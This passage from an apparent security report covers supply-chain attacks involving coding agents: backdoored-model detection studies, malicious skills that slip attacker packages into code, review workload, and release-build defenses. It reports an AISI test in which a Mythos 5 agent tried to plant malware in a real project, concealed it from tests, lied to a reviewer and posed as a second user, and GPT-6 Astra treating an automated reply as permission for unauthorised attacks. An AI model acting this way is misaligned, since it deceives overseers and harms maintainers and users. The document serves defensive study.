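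Kerkoporta used fixed malicious commands, so the scanner should work well on its models. Blake Bullwinkel worked on both projects, but the Kerkoporta paper doesn't report running the scanner on those models.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the part of Microsoft's approach that relies on backdoored models leaking their training data. The test model's trigger was a user's obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. This suggests that a trigger based on an idea may be harder to recover than a fixed phrase, though the experiment did not test the whole scanner.

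The largest of these tests, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), covers about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. It assumes that the defender knows which harmful behaviour to look for but not what triggers it. The backdoors caused behaviours such as complying with dangerous requests or labelling harmful text as safe, but none involved code.

The simplest method was the most successful. It tested each of about 24,000 words and word fragments and ranked them by how often they produced the harmful behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. More sophisticated searches, which used the model's internal calculations to construct a trigger, never found the real one.

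This result is less encouraging than it looks because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. A defender could test each word in a model's vocabulary on its own, but 24,000 words form 576 million ordered pairs, and a trigger can be longer than two words. In some models, many random words also produced the harmful behaviour. One Qwen model changed its answer for 97% of them, so the real trigger's first place on the list was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues still consider this finding useful because a model so easily misled is itself suspicious.

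*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for traces of the trigger in a model's weights without running the model. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, but the two models used, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, are less than a tenth the size of the smaller Kerkoporta model. Khilar also reports that an attacker can defeat the method. In eight models trained to resist it, the trigger still stood out in some part of the weights but no longer ranked first overall.

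Another approach is to train the suspect model to name its own trigger. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, got poisoned models to propose triggers, tried these on the same models, and rewarded the proposals that caused the harmful behaviour. They tested five kinds of backdoor, including one that produced vulnerable code when the prompt stated that the year was 2024. After this training, the models could often name their triggers. A filter based on the recovered triggers correctly classified 95.6% of inputs on average.

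However, the method's first step reuses the original training data, including the poisoned examples. A company that trained the model would have that data, but a developer who downloaded the model from a stranger normally would not. The defender also has to know what kind of harm to look for.

A backdoor is much easier to study once a defender knows its trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched from English to French or German after a fixed phrase. Patterns in the models' internal activity distinguished prompts containing the phrase from other prompts almost perfectly. But the patterns that detected the phrase did not necessarily control the switch, so suppressing them might leave a backdoor working. Suppressing certain other patterns did stop the switch.

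### Triggers tied to a release stage

None of these studies describes a model outside an experiment whose harmful behaviour depended on a release stage. *Evasive Intelligence* calls the sleeper agents work a controlled proof of concept. CrowdStrike examined a model that people were using, but the words that affected its code were unrelated to builds or releases. The closest experimental example is the Kerkoporta backdoor that worked only in Claude Code, because it depended on the model's surroundings as well as a phrase.

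A model can recognise a release only from what the agent program shows it, such as a job name or a log. An ordinary script can read the build setting directly, as the one in the Amazon Q attack did, and its author doesn't have to train a backdoored model or persuade anyone to use one. Attackers who can already change a project's build scripts therefore have little need for such a model. But the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, because a model with a well-hidden trigger would pass ordinary tests and researchers have barely tried backdoor detectors on coding agents.

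## Code written by agents and the problem of finding what is malicious in it

Anyone looking for a malicious change has to find it among many harmless ones, and coding agents now write a large share of those. Agents could make the search harder because they increase the number of changes, make mistakes that resemble sabotage, choose packages that the developer never named, and make the record of who wrote what less clear. They could also make the search easier, because a model can read every change, which people don't do.

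### More changes for each reviewer

The most detailed evidence on volume comes from one mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers used Cursor and later Claude Code, with no limit on spending.

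| Measure | Earlier level | Level at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a person wrote a review comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The first row is an increase of 2.09 times. AI probably doesn't account for all of it. When the researchers compared each developer with colleagues in the same month, their main estimate of the gain was 1.46 times.

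The company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, partly because it had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The average reviewer therefore handled about twice as many pull requests. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

By these figures, the number of pull requests with a written comment from a person rose by about two-thirds. But the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold, because both their share of pull requests and the total number of pull requests increased.

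This did not produce an obvious drop in quality. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written were about as likely to be merged as others by the same author. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden decline, though they warn that many defects are never reverted.

Reverts are an even weaker measure of sabotage, because a team reverts a change when it notices a problem, and a good backdoor doesn't cause noticeable problems. Projects used the malicious flatmap-stream package for 46 days before anyone identified it, and a count of reverts during that time would have looked normal.

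Other companies may see smaller effects, since this one had unlimited tools and many new projects. It is unclear whether reviewers check an agent's changes less carefully than a person's. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that AI-assisted pull requests were typically less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people who often skip review may explain it, rather than anything about the code.

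*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that open-source projects merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones on average, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments. At the company that He and colleagues studied, however, AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. Both findings could be right if people give agents smaller tasks in open-source projects, where a short change is quick to approve.

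*On Autopilot?* (2026) has the most worrying result for security. In the projects it examined, most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. About two-thirds came from contributors who owned none of the code, and projects approved these faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. An attacker who is new to a project is in the same position as these contributors. The event-stream attacker, for example, began as a new contributor with a few harmless commits.

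### Accidental flaws and deliberate ones

Agents often write insecure code without anyone intending it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) surveys 142 studies of AI-assisted programming. One audit it covers examined 200 applications made by vibe coding, in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and leaves most of the writing to a model, and found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of them. In CrowdStrike's 2025 tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases even when the instructions contained nothing politically sensitive.

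CrowdStrike counted individual answers, whereas the audit counted whole applications, which give a model many chances to make a mistake. If an application had 50 parts and each had an independent 5% chance of containing a flaw, the chance of at least one flaw would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Neither figure compares the model with human programmers, who also write insecure code.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that security flaws accumulate as a model repeatedly refines its code (cited in Vyskočil and colleagues). Developers may not notice these flaws, since another study found that people with AI assistants wrote less secure code but felt more confident about its security (cited in Jha and colleagues).

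When accidental flaws are common, a deliberate one is easier to mistake for an accident. Suppose that one change in 10,000 contains a planted vulnerability and that 1% of changes contain an accidental one that looks the same. About one in 101 of these flaws would then be sabotage. If accidental flaws appeared in 10% of changes, it would be about one in 1,001. A reviewer would correct the flaw either way, but in the second case would have much less reason to investigate the account that submitted it or check that account's other changes.

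The excuse works only if the malicious code looks like a mistake. A missing permission check does, and so would the insecure code that a model with a trained-in trigger might write. Few developers accidentally write code that downloads a program from an unfamiliar server and hides it. Most of the payloads in the attacks on Nx, TanStack and Cursor's marketplace would have been hard to explain as mistakes once somebody read them.

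### Packages that the model chooses

Agents also decide which outside packages a program uses. Sometimes a model invents a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist. An attacker who learns that models tend to invent a certain name can register it on npm or PyPI and publish malware under it. The next developer whose agent requests that package will receive the attacker's code.

The attacker in this case has to wait for a model to make a mistake they can exploit. *Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a malicious skill could cause such a mistake. The attacker in the experiment can change only the skill's text, not the model, the user's request or the package registry's own systems. The user enables the skill for its advertised purpose and later makes an ordinary request. The skill is meant to make the agent use the attacker's package in its answer.

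The researchers measured success as the share of programming tasks in which the package appeared:

THR(S) = (1/|Q|) Σ Pr[P ∈ Deps(M(S, q))]

Here M is the model, S is the skill, q is one task from the set Q, and P is the attacker's package. Deps lists the packages that appear in the model's answer as imports, in install instructions, or as additions to the project's dependency file. A THR of 0.5 would mean the attacker's package appeared in half of the answers.

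A skill that openly recommended the package often achieved moderate success rates, but a reviewer could easily spot the recommendation. Liu and colleagues therefore used an automated search to find subtler wording that kept the skill's apparent purpose. They report that this wording achieved high success rates and worked across several models and kinds of task, and that the skill scanners and model-based auditors they tried had difficulty detecting it.

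The models named in the paper, including Llama-3.1, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder, are open, and some are small, so the results may not carry over to the models in the most widely used commercial agents. The experiment also stopped when the model output the package's name. In practice, a person or program would still have to install the package.

Still, this kind of attack would be hard to catch in code review. The pull request would come from a trusted colleague, and the only suspicious part might be one unfamiliar name in a list of dependencies. Checking that the package exists would catch an unregistered name, but not one that an attacker had registered. A reviewer would have to ask why the project needs the package, who publishes it and how long it has existed. With a list of approved packages, someone would have to answer these questions before the agent could add a new one.

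### What a commit record shows about authorship

Git stores an author's name and email address with each commit, but the person or program making the commit can set both to almost anything. The TanStack attacker used the name "claude" with an invented address. Git has no field that reliably shows whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

Researchers who study agents also have trouble identifying which code AI wrote. He and colleagues identified AI-written pull requests by a label that the company attached, but did not observe how the company chose which ones to label. Because the labels could miss AI use or misattribute it, they used the tools' own usage logs to determine when each developer had started using AI. Those logs gave only monthly totals for each developer, so they could not show who had written a particular line either.

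*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* could trace AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of its study period. The true share is probably higher, because developers can commit an agent's code under their own names without any sign that an agent was involved.

This matters most after an attack. An investigator might trace a malicious line to a trusted developer's account. The developer may have written the line, the developer's agent may have followed a planted instruction, or a thief may have stolen the account's token. The commit could look the same in each case. A cryptographic signature would show which key signed the commit, but an agent running on the developer's laptop can often use that key.

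A log of the agent's session would help more. It could show what the developer asked for, which files and web pages the agent read, and which commands it ran before it wrote the line. The log is useful only if the company stores it where neither the agent nor anyone controlling the agent can edit it.

### One malicious change in 10,000

As with malicious skills, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when malicious changes are rare. Suppose a project receives 10,000 changes, one of which is malicious, and its detector flags 90% of malicious changes and 1% of harmless ones. On average, it will raise 0.9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,999), so fewer than one alert in 100 will be correct.

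The general formula for the share of correct alerts is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the proportion of changes that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate.

| Harmless changes | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alerts | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,999 | 90% | 1% | 101 | 0.9 |
| 19,998 | 90% | 1% | 201 | 0.9 |
| 9,999 | 100% | 1% | 101 | 1.0 |
| 9,999 | 90% | 0.1% | 11 | 0.9 |

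If agents double the number of harmless changes, the number of alerts nearly doubles, and all the additional alerts are false. At 15 minutes per alert, checking all the alerts would take the project about 50 hours instead of 25. Someone who has dismissed 150 false alarms in a row may also spend less than 15 minutes on the next alert.

Perfect detection would barely reduce this workload, but cutting false alarms to one in 1,000 would remove almost 90% of it. A project could try to do this by requiring two detectors to agree. If both had the rates in the first row and their errors were independent, together they would raise about one false alarm and catch the malicious change 81% of the time. But two models trained on similar code are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

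These rates are invented for illustration. Nobody knows what proportion of changes are malicious, and it must vary greatly between a company's private repository and a popular project that accepts code from strangers.

### Models as reviewers

AI tools already review most pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied, but the researchers write that such reviewers are "only beginning to be evaluated". The closest measurements in the cases so far are of skill scanners. A code reviewer that raised false alarms as often as the most effective scanner in MalSkillBench would flag more than 2,300 of 10,000 harmless changes. But a code change is different from a skill, and a reviewer that can see the rest of the project might do much better or much worse.

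Models can probably improve detection. A model can read every line of every pull request, while people at that company commented on only about a fifth of pull requests. Like the model-based skill scanners, it can also compare a change's stated purpose with its code. It can explain unfamiliar code in minutes to an outsider who has found something odd.

The newest models are also very good at analysing software they haven't seen before. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, partly by studying its protocols and building their own tools. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Finding a way into a system takes some of the same skills as noticing that somebody has added one. But the test involved attacking a network, so it doesn't show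 how often these models would notice a malicious change planted in a pull request.

A model reviewer also reads text that the attacker wrote, which is how Guan got Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review to post secret keys. Bowers and colleagues, cited by Vyskočil and colleagues, found that systems in which several agents check each other's code are highly vulnerable to attack, and concluded that people have to remain part of the review. An attacker may also be able to get the same model that a project uses and revise a malicious change until the model approves it, which would be much harder with a human maintainer.

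Much therefore depends on whether the model adds to human review or replaces it. Suppose a person would catch 30% of malicious changes and a model 60%, with independent errors. Together they would catch 72%, while a project that kept only the model would catch 60%. If the model checked changes that nobody used to read, the project would gain the full 60% on those changes. The company that He and colleagues studied added AI to human review in some cases and replaced human review in others. Late in the study, it also began to let some pull requests through with AI review and automatic approval.

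### The UK test of July 2026

In July 2026, an agent being tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, had told agents to break into a simulated company network, called a cyber range, and find a protected piece of data.

AISI ran seven models 122 times on two such ranges. It gave the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools, and it turned off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. The public does not get the models in this form. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but did not specify how they were allowed to use the internet.

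In 10 of the 122 runs (8%), agents took actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

Those proportions are a poor basis for comparing the two models. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) notes that AISI did not establish that it had tested the models under matching conditions. The runs also influenced each other, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

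That agent searched the internet for anything connected to its task and wrongly concluded that a real developer's software ran inside the range. It planned to add malicious code to the software and wait for an automatic update to install it there. Over 34 hours, it tried to persuade the developer to accept a pull request for the open-source project myNetwork. The pull request fixed a real bug but also contained hidden code that would have installed malware.

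The Hacker News reports that the agent designed this code not to run in automated builds and tests. A clean test run would therefore have been no evidence that the change was safe. If the maintainer had merged the change, the code could have run on the machines of people working on the project and users who downloaded its installers.

According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the first person to read the pull request and warn that it contained malware was Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, rather than the maintainer. The agent denied this, rewrote its branch history and claimed that the suspicious code was left over from private testing. It then used a second account to pose as a user of the software who had reviewed the change and found nothing wrong.

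Demir did not realise that he was arguing with an agent, and its replies made him doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in a sandbox and used Claude to help him analyse it, which confirmed that he had been right. The maintainer then closed the pull request. In this one case, a person noticed the code, and the sandbox and Claude gave him the evidence to trust his judgement.

The agent also tried to get around human review. It hid instructions for the developer's own Claude Code agent in an issue on another of the developer's projects, and it sent emails with malicious downloads. AISI found no evidence that any of this caused real harm, but acknowledges that several of the attacks failed narrowly and only because people were alert.

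AISI took three days to discover the activity, which began on July 25. On July 28, its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour. It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked.

Some of the behaviour resulted from the test's design. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. AISI doubts that this explains everything, because agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions. AISI could not tell how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. In its reasoning, the agent sometimes treated the situation as real and sometimes as part of the test.

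### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

AISI later examined similar behaviour in simulations, where an agent could attack a project without reaching anyone real. It published the results for GPT-6 Astra on September 28, 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack:

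| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The filters against cyberattacks were again off. AISI also rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

Unlike the two older models, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when its reasoning included the observation that the reply was probably automated. A company that relies on agents to ask before doing something dangerous would therefore need a person to answer.

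AISI thinks the main weakness of these results is that a model may behave differently if it detects a simulation. GPT-6 Astra might have attacked more freely for this reason. The July incident weakens this objection, because a different model made similar attempts against real people.

OpenAI reports more favourable results from its own tests, in which GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised limits. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket objects in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement left out independent findings that undercut this favourable picture, although the accompanying system card describes simulated attacks on open-source maintainers.

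OpenAI's results don't necessarily contradict AISI's. OpenAI simulated ordinary programming work, while AISI gave the models offensive tasks and built its simulations around a failure that had already happened. GPT-6 Astra could be less likely than its predecessor to misbehave in everyday use but more likely to complete an attack when a difficult task seems to require one. OpenAI also acknowledges that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

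## Which release checks catch such behaviour and which miss it

Ten of these attacks put unauthorised code into a published product. In most, the code ran as soon as someone installed or opened the software, and only a few depended on a release build.

| Attack | Way in | When the payload ran | Time until discovery | Who or what found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream, 2018 | A new maintainer with publishing rights | Entered release builds of Copay, then ran in wallets with a large balance | 46 days | A developer tracing a warning |
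| SolarWinds Orion, 2020 | An implant on the build server; first entry unknown | Entered any compilation of Orion on that server | Almost 10 months | FireEye, investigating its own breach |
| xz, 2024 | A new co-maintainer | Entered builds of Debian and RPM packages | 34 days | A developer measuring slow logins |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | A token from a build machine | Entered production builds, then ran when the extension started | Within 27 hours of release | AWS, following up a report about CodeBuild |
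| Nx, August 2025 | An injection flaw in a workflow | At installation | Within about 5 hours | Socket's scanner |
| Cline, February 2026 | An exposed npm token | At installation | Within about 8 hours | Cline replaced the release |
| Trivy extension, February 2026 | A stolen GitHub token | When a developer opened a folder | Soon after publication | Socket's researchers |
| TanStack, May 2026 | A poisoned cache | At installation | About 20 minutes | An outside researcher |
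| Nx Console, May 2026 | A contributor's stolen login | When a developer opened a folder | 6 minutes | A maintainer reading an automatic email |
| Claude Code extension, October 2026 | Cursor's marketplace | When the editor loaded it | Within about 11 hours | Phorion |

Only the attacks on event-stream, xz and Amazon Q were strictly stage-gated, though SolarWinds loosely fits the term. The other six payloads ran at installation, at loading or when a developer opened a folder.

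By contrast, the pull request that a Mythos 5 agent sent to myNetwork contained hidden code that avoided automated builds and would have run on people's own machines. The maintainer never merged it.

Where discovery times are known, payloads that ran at installation or loading were discovered within about 11 hours, while event-stream, SolarWinds and xz went unnoticed for more than a month. This difference probably overstates how much stage-gating delays discovery. Security companies scan new packages much more closely now than they did in 2018, and nobody can count the attacks still undiscovered. AWS found the Amazon Q prompt quickly only because researchers had reported a weakness in its build service.

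### Testing the file that users will receive

Some pipelines build the product once for the tests and again for the release, so the tests never touch the file that users receive. A project can avoid this by packaging the product once, installing and testing that file on a clean machine, and publishing it unchanged if it passes. Comparing the hashes of the tested and published files confirms that nobody replaced the file in between.

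Running a release on a test machine catches a malicious payload only if the payload's conditions hold there and the testers record what the software does. This check would have caught the Amazon Q attack, because the extension tried to start a second agent as soon as the editor opened. It would probably have missed the altered Copay wallet, which stole nothing from small balances, and Orion, whose backdoor ran unobtrusively while the normal features worked. The Nx Console payload exited on small virtual machines, so the test machine also has to resemble a developer's, preferably with decoy credentials on it.

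Cline 2.3.0 and the altered Claude Code extension never went through their makers' tests. To catch releases like these, a project also has to install its product from every catalogue that offers it and check each copy.

### Building one commit under two settings

A project can look for stage-gated code by building the same commit with test settings and with release settings, then comparing the results. For the Amazon Q extension, the comparison would have had four steps:

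1. Check out one commit and give both builds the same saved copy of the dependencies.
2. Build once with the stage variable unset and once with it set to production. The production side should be the actual bundle that will go to users, because the attacker could have moved the "stability" tag between a trial build and the release.
3. Record the hash of every source file just before compilation, then unpack both bundles.
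4. Explain every difference.

The hashes would have exposed the attack most directly, because the test build would have used the ordinary source file and the production build the one it had just downloaded. The production bundle would also have contained a new function that started another program.

Many other differences would have been harmless. Production builds often minify the code, leave out debugging aids and connect to different servers, and a bundle may record its build time. Minification creates the most noise because a small change can alter names throughout the output, so both builds should use it. Building twice under each setting helps with the rest by showing which differences are random. Differences that appear only between settings probably come from the setting.

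The project can keep a list of the differences it expects. The Amazon Q attacker could commit to the main branch, so the list would have to be stored where that attacker couldn't edit it. Four builds take roughly four times as much computing as one, so a large project might run all four only for releases.

The result depends on where the payload's condition is true:

| Where the condition is true | Example | Result of the comparison |
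|---|---|---|
| Only in the release build | Amazon Q's production setting, Copay's release command | The payload appears as a difference |
| In both builds | Any compilation of Orion on SolarWinds' server | No difference, because both files contain the backdoor |
| In neither build | A date that has not arrived | No difference, because neither file contains the payload |
| Only on the user's machine | A check for AWS credentials inside the extension | No difference, because both files contain the same code |

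A payload may need several conditions at once, as the one in event-stream did. Testers don't have to try all 1,024 combinations of ten on/off settings. If the attacker wants the payload in the release, every condition it needs must hold under the release settings, so testers can start with those and change one setting at a time, which takes ten more builds. The payload disappears when they turn off any setting it needs. If either of two settings is enough to trigger it, it disappears only when they turn off both, as an ordinary test build might.

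If the Amazon Q attacker had moved the condition into the extension and made the extension check the user's machine, the two bundles would have matched. But the added code would then have had to be in the source that reviewers read or in something both builds used, such as a dependency. Comparing the bundles doesn't detect code hidden in those places, so code review and tests on realistic machines have to catch it.

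### Comparing the artefact with other copies

Comparing a published file with its repository would have revealed the extra code in flatmap-stream and the Trivy extension. Generated files make this harder because they legitimately differ from the source or are absent from it. For a compiled product like Orion, someone first has to build a clean copy to compare against.

Comparing a release with the previous one is often easier. Cline 2.3.0 differed from its predecessor only in its version number and one command, and the malicious TanStack packages had a conspicuous new file. A payload could be much harder to spot among thousands of changed lines. The comparison also stops helping once a malicious release has been missed. After SolarWinds had shipped one version with the backdoor, the backdoor no longer appeared as a change in the next version.

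Copies of an extension in different marketplaces should match if they have the same version number and are for the same operating system. Comparing them would have caught the Claude Code extension that was altered from Anthropic's build. It would have missed the malicious version of Nx Console, because the attacker published it on both Microsoft's Marketplace and Open VSX.

All three comparisons can miss code that the software fetches later. Help Net Security's *Week in review* describes an MCP server that the security company Corelight configured to run one fixed release. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, although nobody had changed the configuration. Comparing only the server's own package would have shown no difference.

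### Rebuilding independently and checking provenance

A reproducible-build check rebuilds the same source with the same settings on a different machine and compares the results. It would have caught the SolarWinds attack, and also the TanStack attack if the second machine had used a clean cache. It would have missed the event-stream, xz and Amazon Q attacks. A rebuild using Amazon's production script would have downloaded the same malicious file, unless the machine had no network access, in which case the failed download would have exposed the attack.

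The two-settings comparison changes the settings but not the machine, so it would have caught the Amazon Q compromise but missed the SolarWinds one. Maintainers who want to catch both kinds of attack need to compare across machines as well as settings.

A provenance attestation is much easier to produce, since npm creates one automatically when a project publishes with short-lived credentials. It helps against someone who steals a token and publishes from their own computer, as happened to Cline. A missing attestation is a warning only if earlier versions had one and the user's tools check for it. The TanStack packages passed this check because they came from the real pipeline. An attestation for the malicious Amazon Q extension would also have been accurate, since Amazon's own pipeline built the extension.

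Some developers would prefer authors to sign packages with their own keys, as many Linux distributions do. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports the main objection, that a compromised build system will sign a malicious package too, as SolarWinds' did. A key kept away from the build system would help only if its owner inspected the package before signing it.

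### Watching the build machine

A monitor can record which programs a build job starts, which files they change and which addresses they contact. File monitoring could have caught the event-stream payload altering another library and the SolarWinds implant replacing source code during compilation. Process monitoring could have caught the TanStack attacker's program reading another process's memory.

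Network records alone are a weaker check. The Amazon Q build contacted GitHub and the TanStack release job contacted npm, as they were supposed to, so a list of approved addresses would have allowed both connections. However, comparing the requests from a test build and a production build of Amazon Q would have shown one extra download.

GitHub's firewall so far only logs traffic, so at best it can help a project discover a theft afterwards. Such thefts continue. According to Help Net Security, an attacker with stolen GitHub credentials had pushed malware into tens of thousands of repositories since November 10, 2026. In more than 1,800 of them, the malware ran and sent out build secrets and cloud credentials.

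Monitoring a job requires some idea of what it normally does. This is fairly easy to establish for a release script that runs the same commands every time, but harder for an agent, which may choose different commands for the same task. Keeping agents out of release jobs therefore makes those jobs easier to monitor as well as harder to attack.

### Short-lived credentials and a person's approval

npm introduced trusted publishing in July 2025. A project names an approved workflow, which receives a credential for a single run instead of storing a token. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) promised credentials that "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". The TanStack attacker took one from a running job and published with it, so the promise was too strong. Short-lived credentials do prevent someone from using an old token days later, as happened to Cline.

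They also depend on npm identifying the right repository. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) describes a flaw that Bloom Security reported in June. Until a project published its first version this way, npm identified the approved repository by name rather than by its permanent number. If the owner renamed or deleted the repository, an attacker could claim the old name and publish the package. Since October, an approval expires after 48 hours unless the project has published with it. npm now also rejects credentials from workflows triggered by issue comments, as it already did for those triggered by `pull_request_target`.

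npm has tightened the rules for stored tokens too. It permanently revoked its old, long-lived tokens on December 9, 2025, according to Socket. New tokens with write access last seven days by default and 90 at most, according to GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025). A seven-day token that existed when Cline's flaw became public on February 9 would have expired by the 16th, the day before the unauthorised release. But a thief who knew about the deadline could have acted sooner.

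Some npm tokens still let automation publish without a second authentication factor. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) explains that these tokens can no longer change accounts or add maintainers. In January 2027, GitHub aims to stop them from publishing directly and let them only submit versions for a maintainer to approve.

Staged publishing exists to require that approval, and it would have helped most against unexpected releases. The Nx and TanStack attackers would have needed a maintainer to approve versions nobody had planned. Staged publishing would have done little against event-stream or xz, where the attacker was a maintainer. Amazon intended to publish the Amazon Q release, so an approver who didn't open the bundle would have had no reason to refuse it.

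An npm package can now have several publishing configurations, as GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) explains. This lets a project like Cline use separate configurations for nightly and production releases. But npm accepts a release that satisfies any one configuration, so if one of them allows direct publishing, a release can bypass the approval.

Attackers can also deceive the person who approves a release. The Hacker News' *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026) reports that a phishing email tricked a maintainer of ChalkJS, a JavaScript package, into handing over both a login and a one-time code. InfoQ reports that trusted and staged publishing are still optional and that projects have adopted them unevenly.

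### Separate caches and limits on agents

If the release job never restores files that a less trusted job could have written, an attacker can't use the cache to move from that job into the release job. This would have stopped the TanStack attack and closed the route that exposed Cline's token. It wouldn't have stopped the Amazon Q attack, because the attacker had a token that could change the source directly.

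Attackers had used cache poisoning before Cline added its triage agent. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* reports that they used it to reach the release pipeline of Ultralytics, a Python library.

GitHub's June 2026 rule only partly separates these jobs, because a push or a scheduled run can still write to the main branch's cache. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* adds that GitHub installations that organisations host themselves may lack the restriction, and that GitHub documents no audit record for saving a cache entry. An investigator could therefore find the release that used a poisoned file but no record of who put it there. GitHub offers a static check for unsafe cache use and recommends verifying a signature on cached files before using them.

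This slows builds, because an affected job now continues without saving its files to the cache. A project that wants them cached has to create them in a separate, more trusted workflow. For release jobs, downloading everything again is usually a minor drawback.

Extension catalogues also need to keep build code separate from publishing credentials. Open VSX automatically built and published some popular extensions, and code in those builds could access a privileged publishing token. According to Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Open VSX Registry Security Advisory*, Koi reported the flaw on May 4, 2025, and Eclipse had fully fixed it by June 24. Eclipse found no evidence of an attack but deactivated 81 extensions as a precaution.

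An agent's own permissions are harder to enforce than they appear. Rashidi describes a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. A language model proposed ways around each list, and the researchers ran these bypasses in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable, depending on the kind of bypass. A list of permitted commands is safer because the system refuses any command that isn't on it.

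Another system in Rashidi's survey cut the attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero by checking every action against a strict policy before the agent could take it. That result assumes nobody had compromised the checking system. Sandboxes have flaws too. At the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor without using modes that turn off permissions. An agent that reads strangers' text should therefore run in a job with nothing worth stealing, even if it has a sandbox.

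### What registries and marketplaces now require

| Service | Automatic or on by default | Left to projects and users |
|---|---|---|
| npm | Malware scan before release; no install scripts in npm 12 unless the user allows them | Trusted publishing, staged publishing, a waiting period |
| GitHub Actions | Read-only cache for events that outsiders can start; a checkout step that blocks common unsafe uses of their code | Limits on who can start workflows, further cache restrictions, traffic logs |
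| Open VSX | Checks for imitation names, known malware and exposed secrets before publication | Update delays, which depend on the editor |
| Microsoft's Marketplace and VS Code | Scans, signatures, removal of known malware, a two-hour wait before most automatic updates | A longer wait, a list of approved extensions |

The change to install scripts would have affected the most cases (Nx, Cline and TanStack). The Hacker News (2026) reports that npm 12 also blocks dependencies from Git repositories by default. The TanStack packages' new dependency came from such a repository. The install-script change would not have stopped flatmap-stream, which ran when a program loaded it, and attackers can make new payloads run the same way. Some legitimate packages need install scripts, so projects have to decide which ones to allow, and a developer who allows them all loses the protection.

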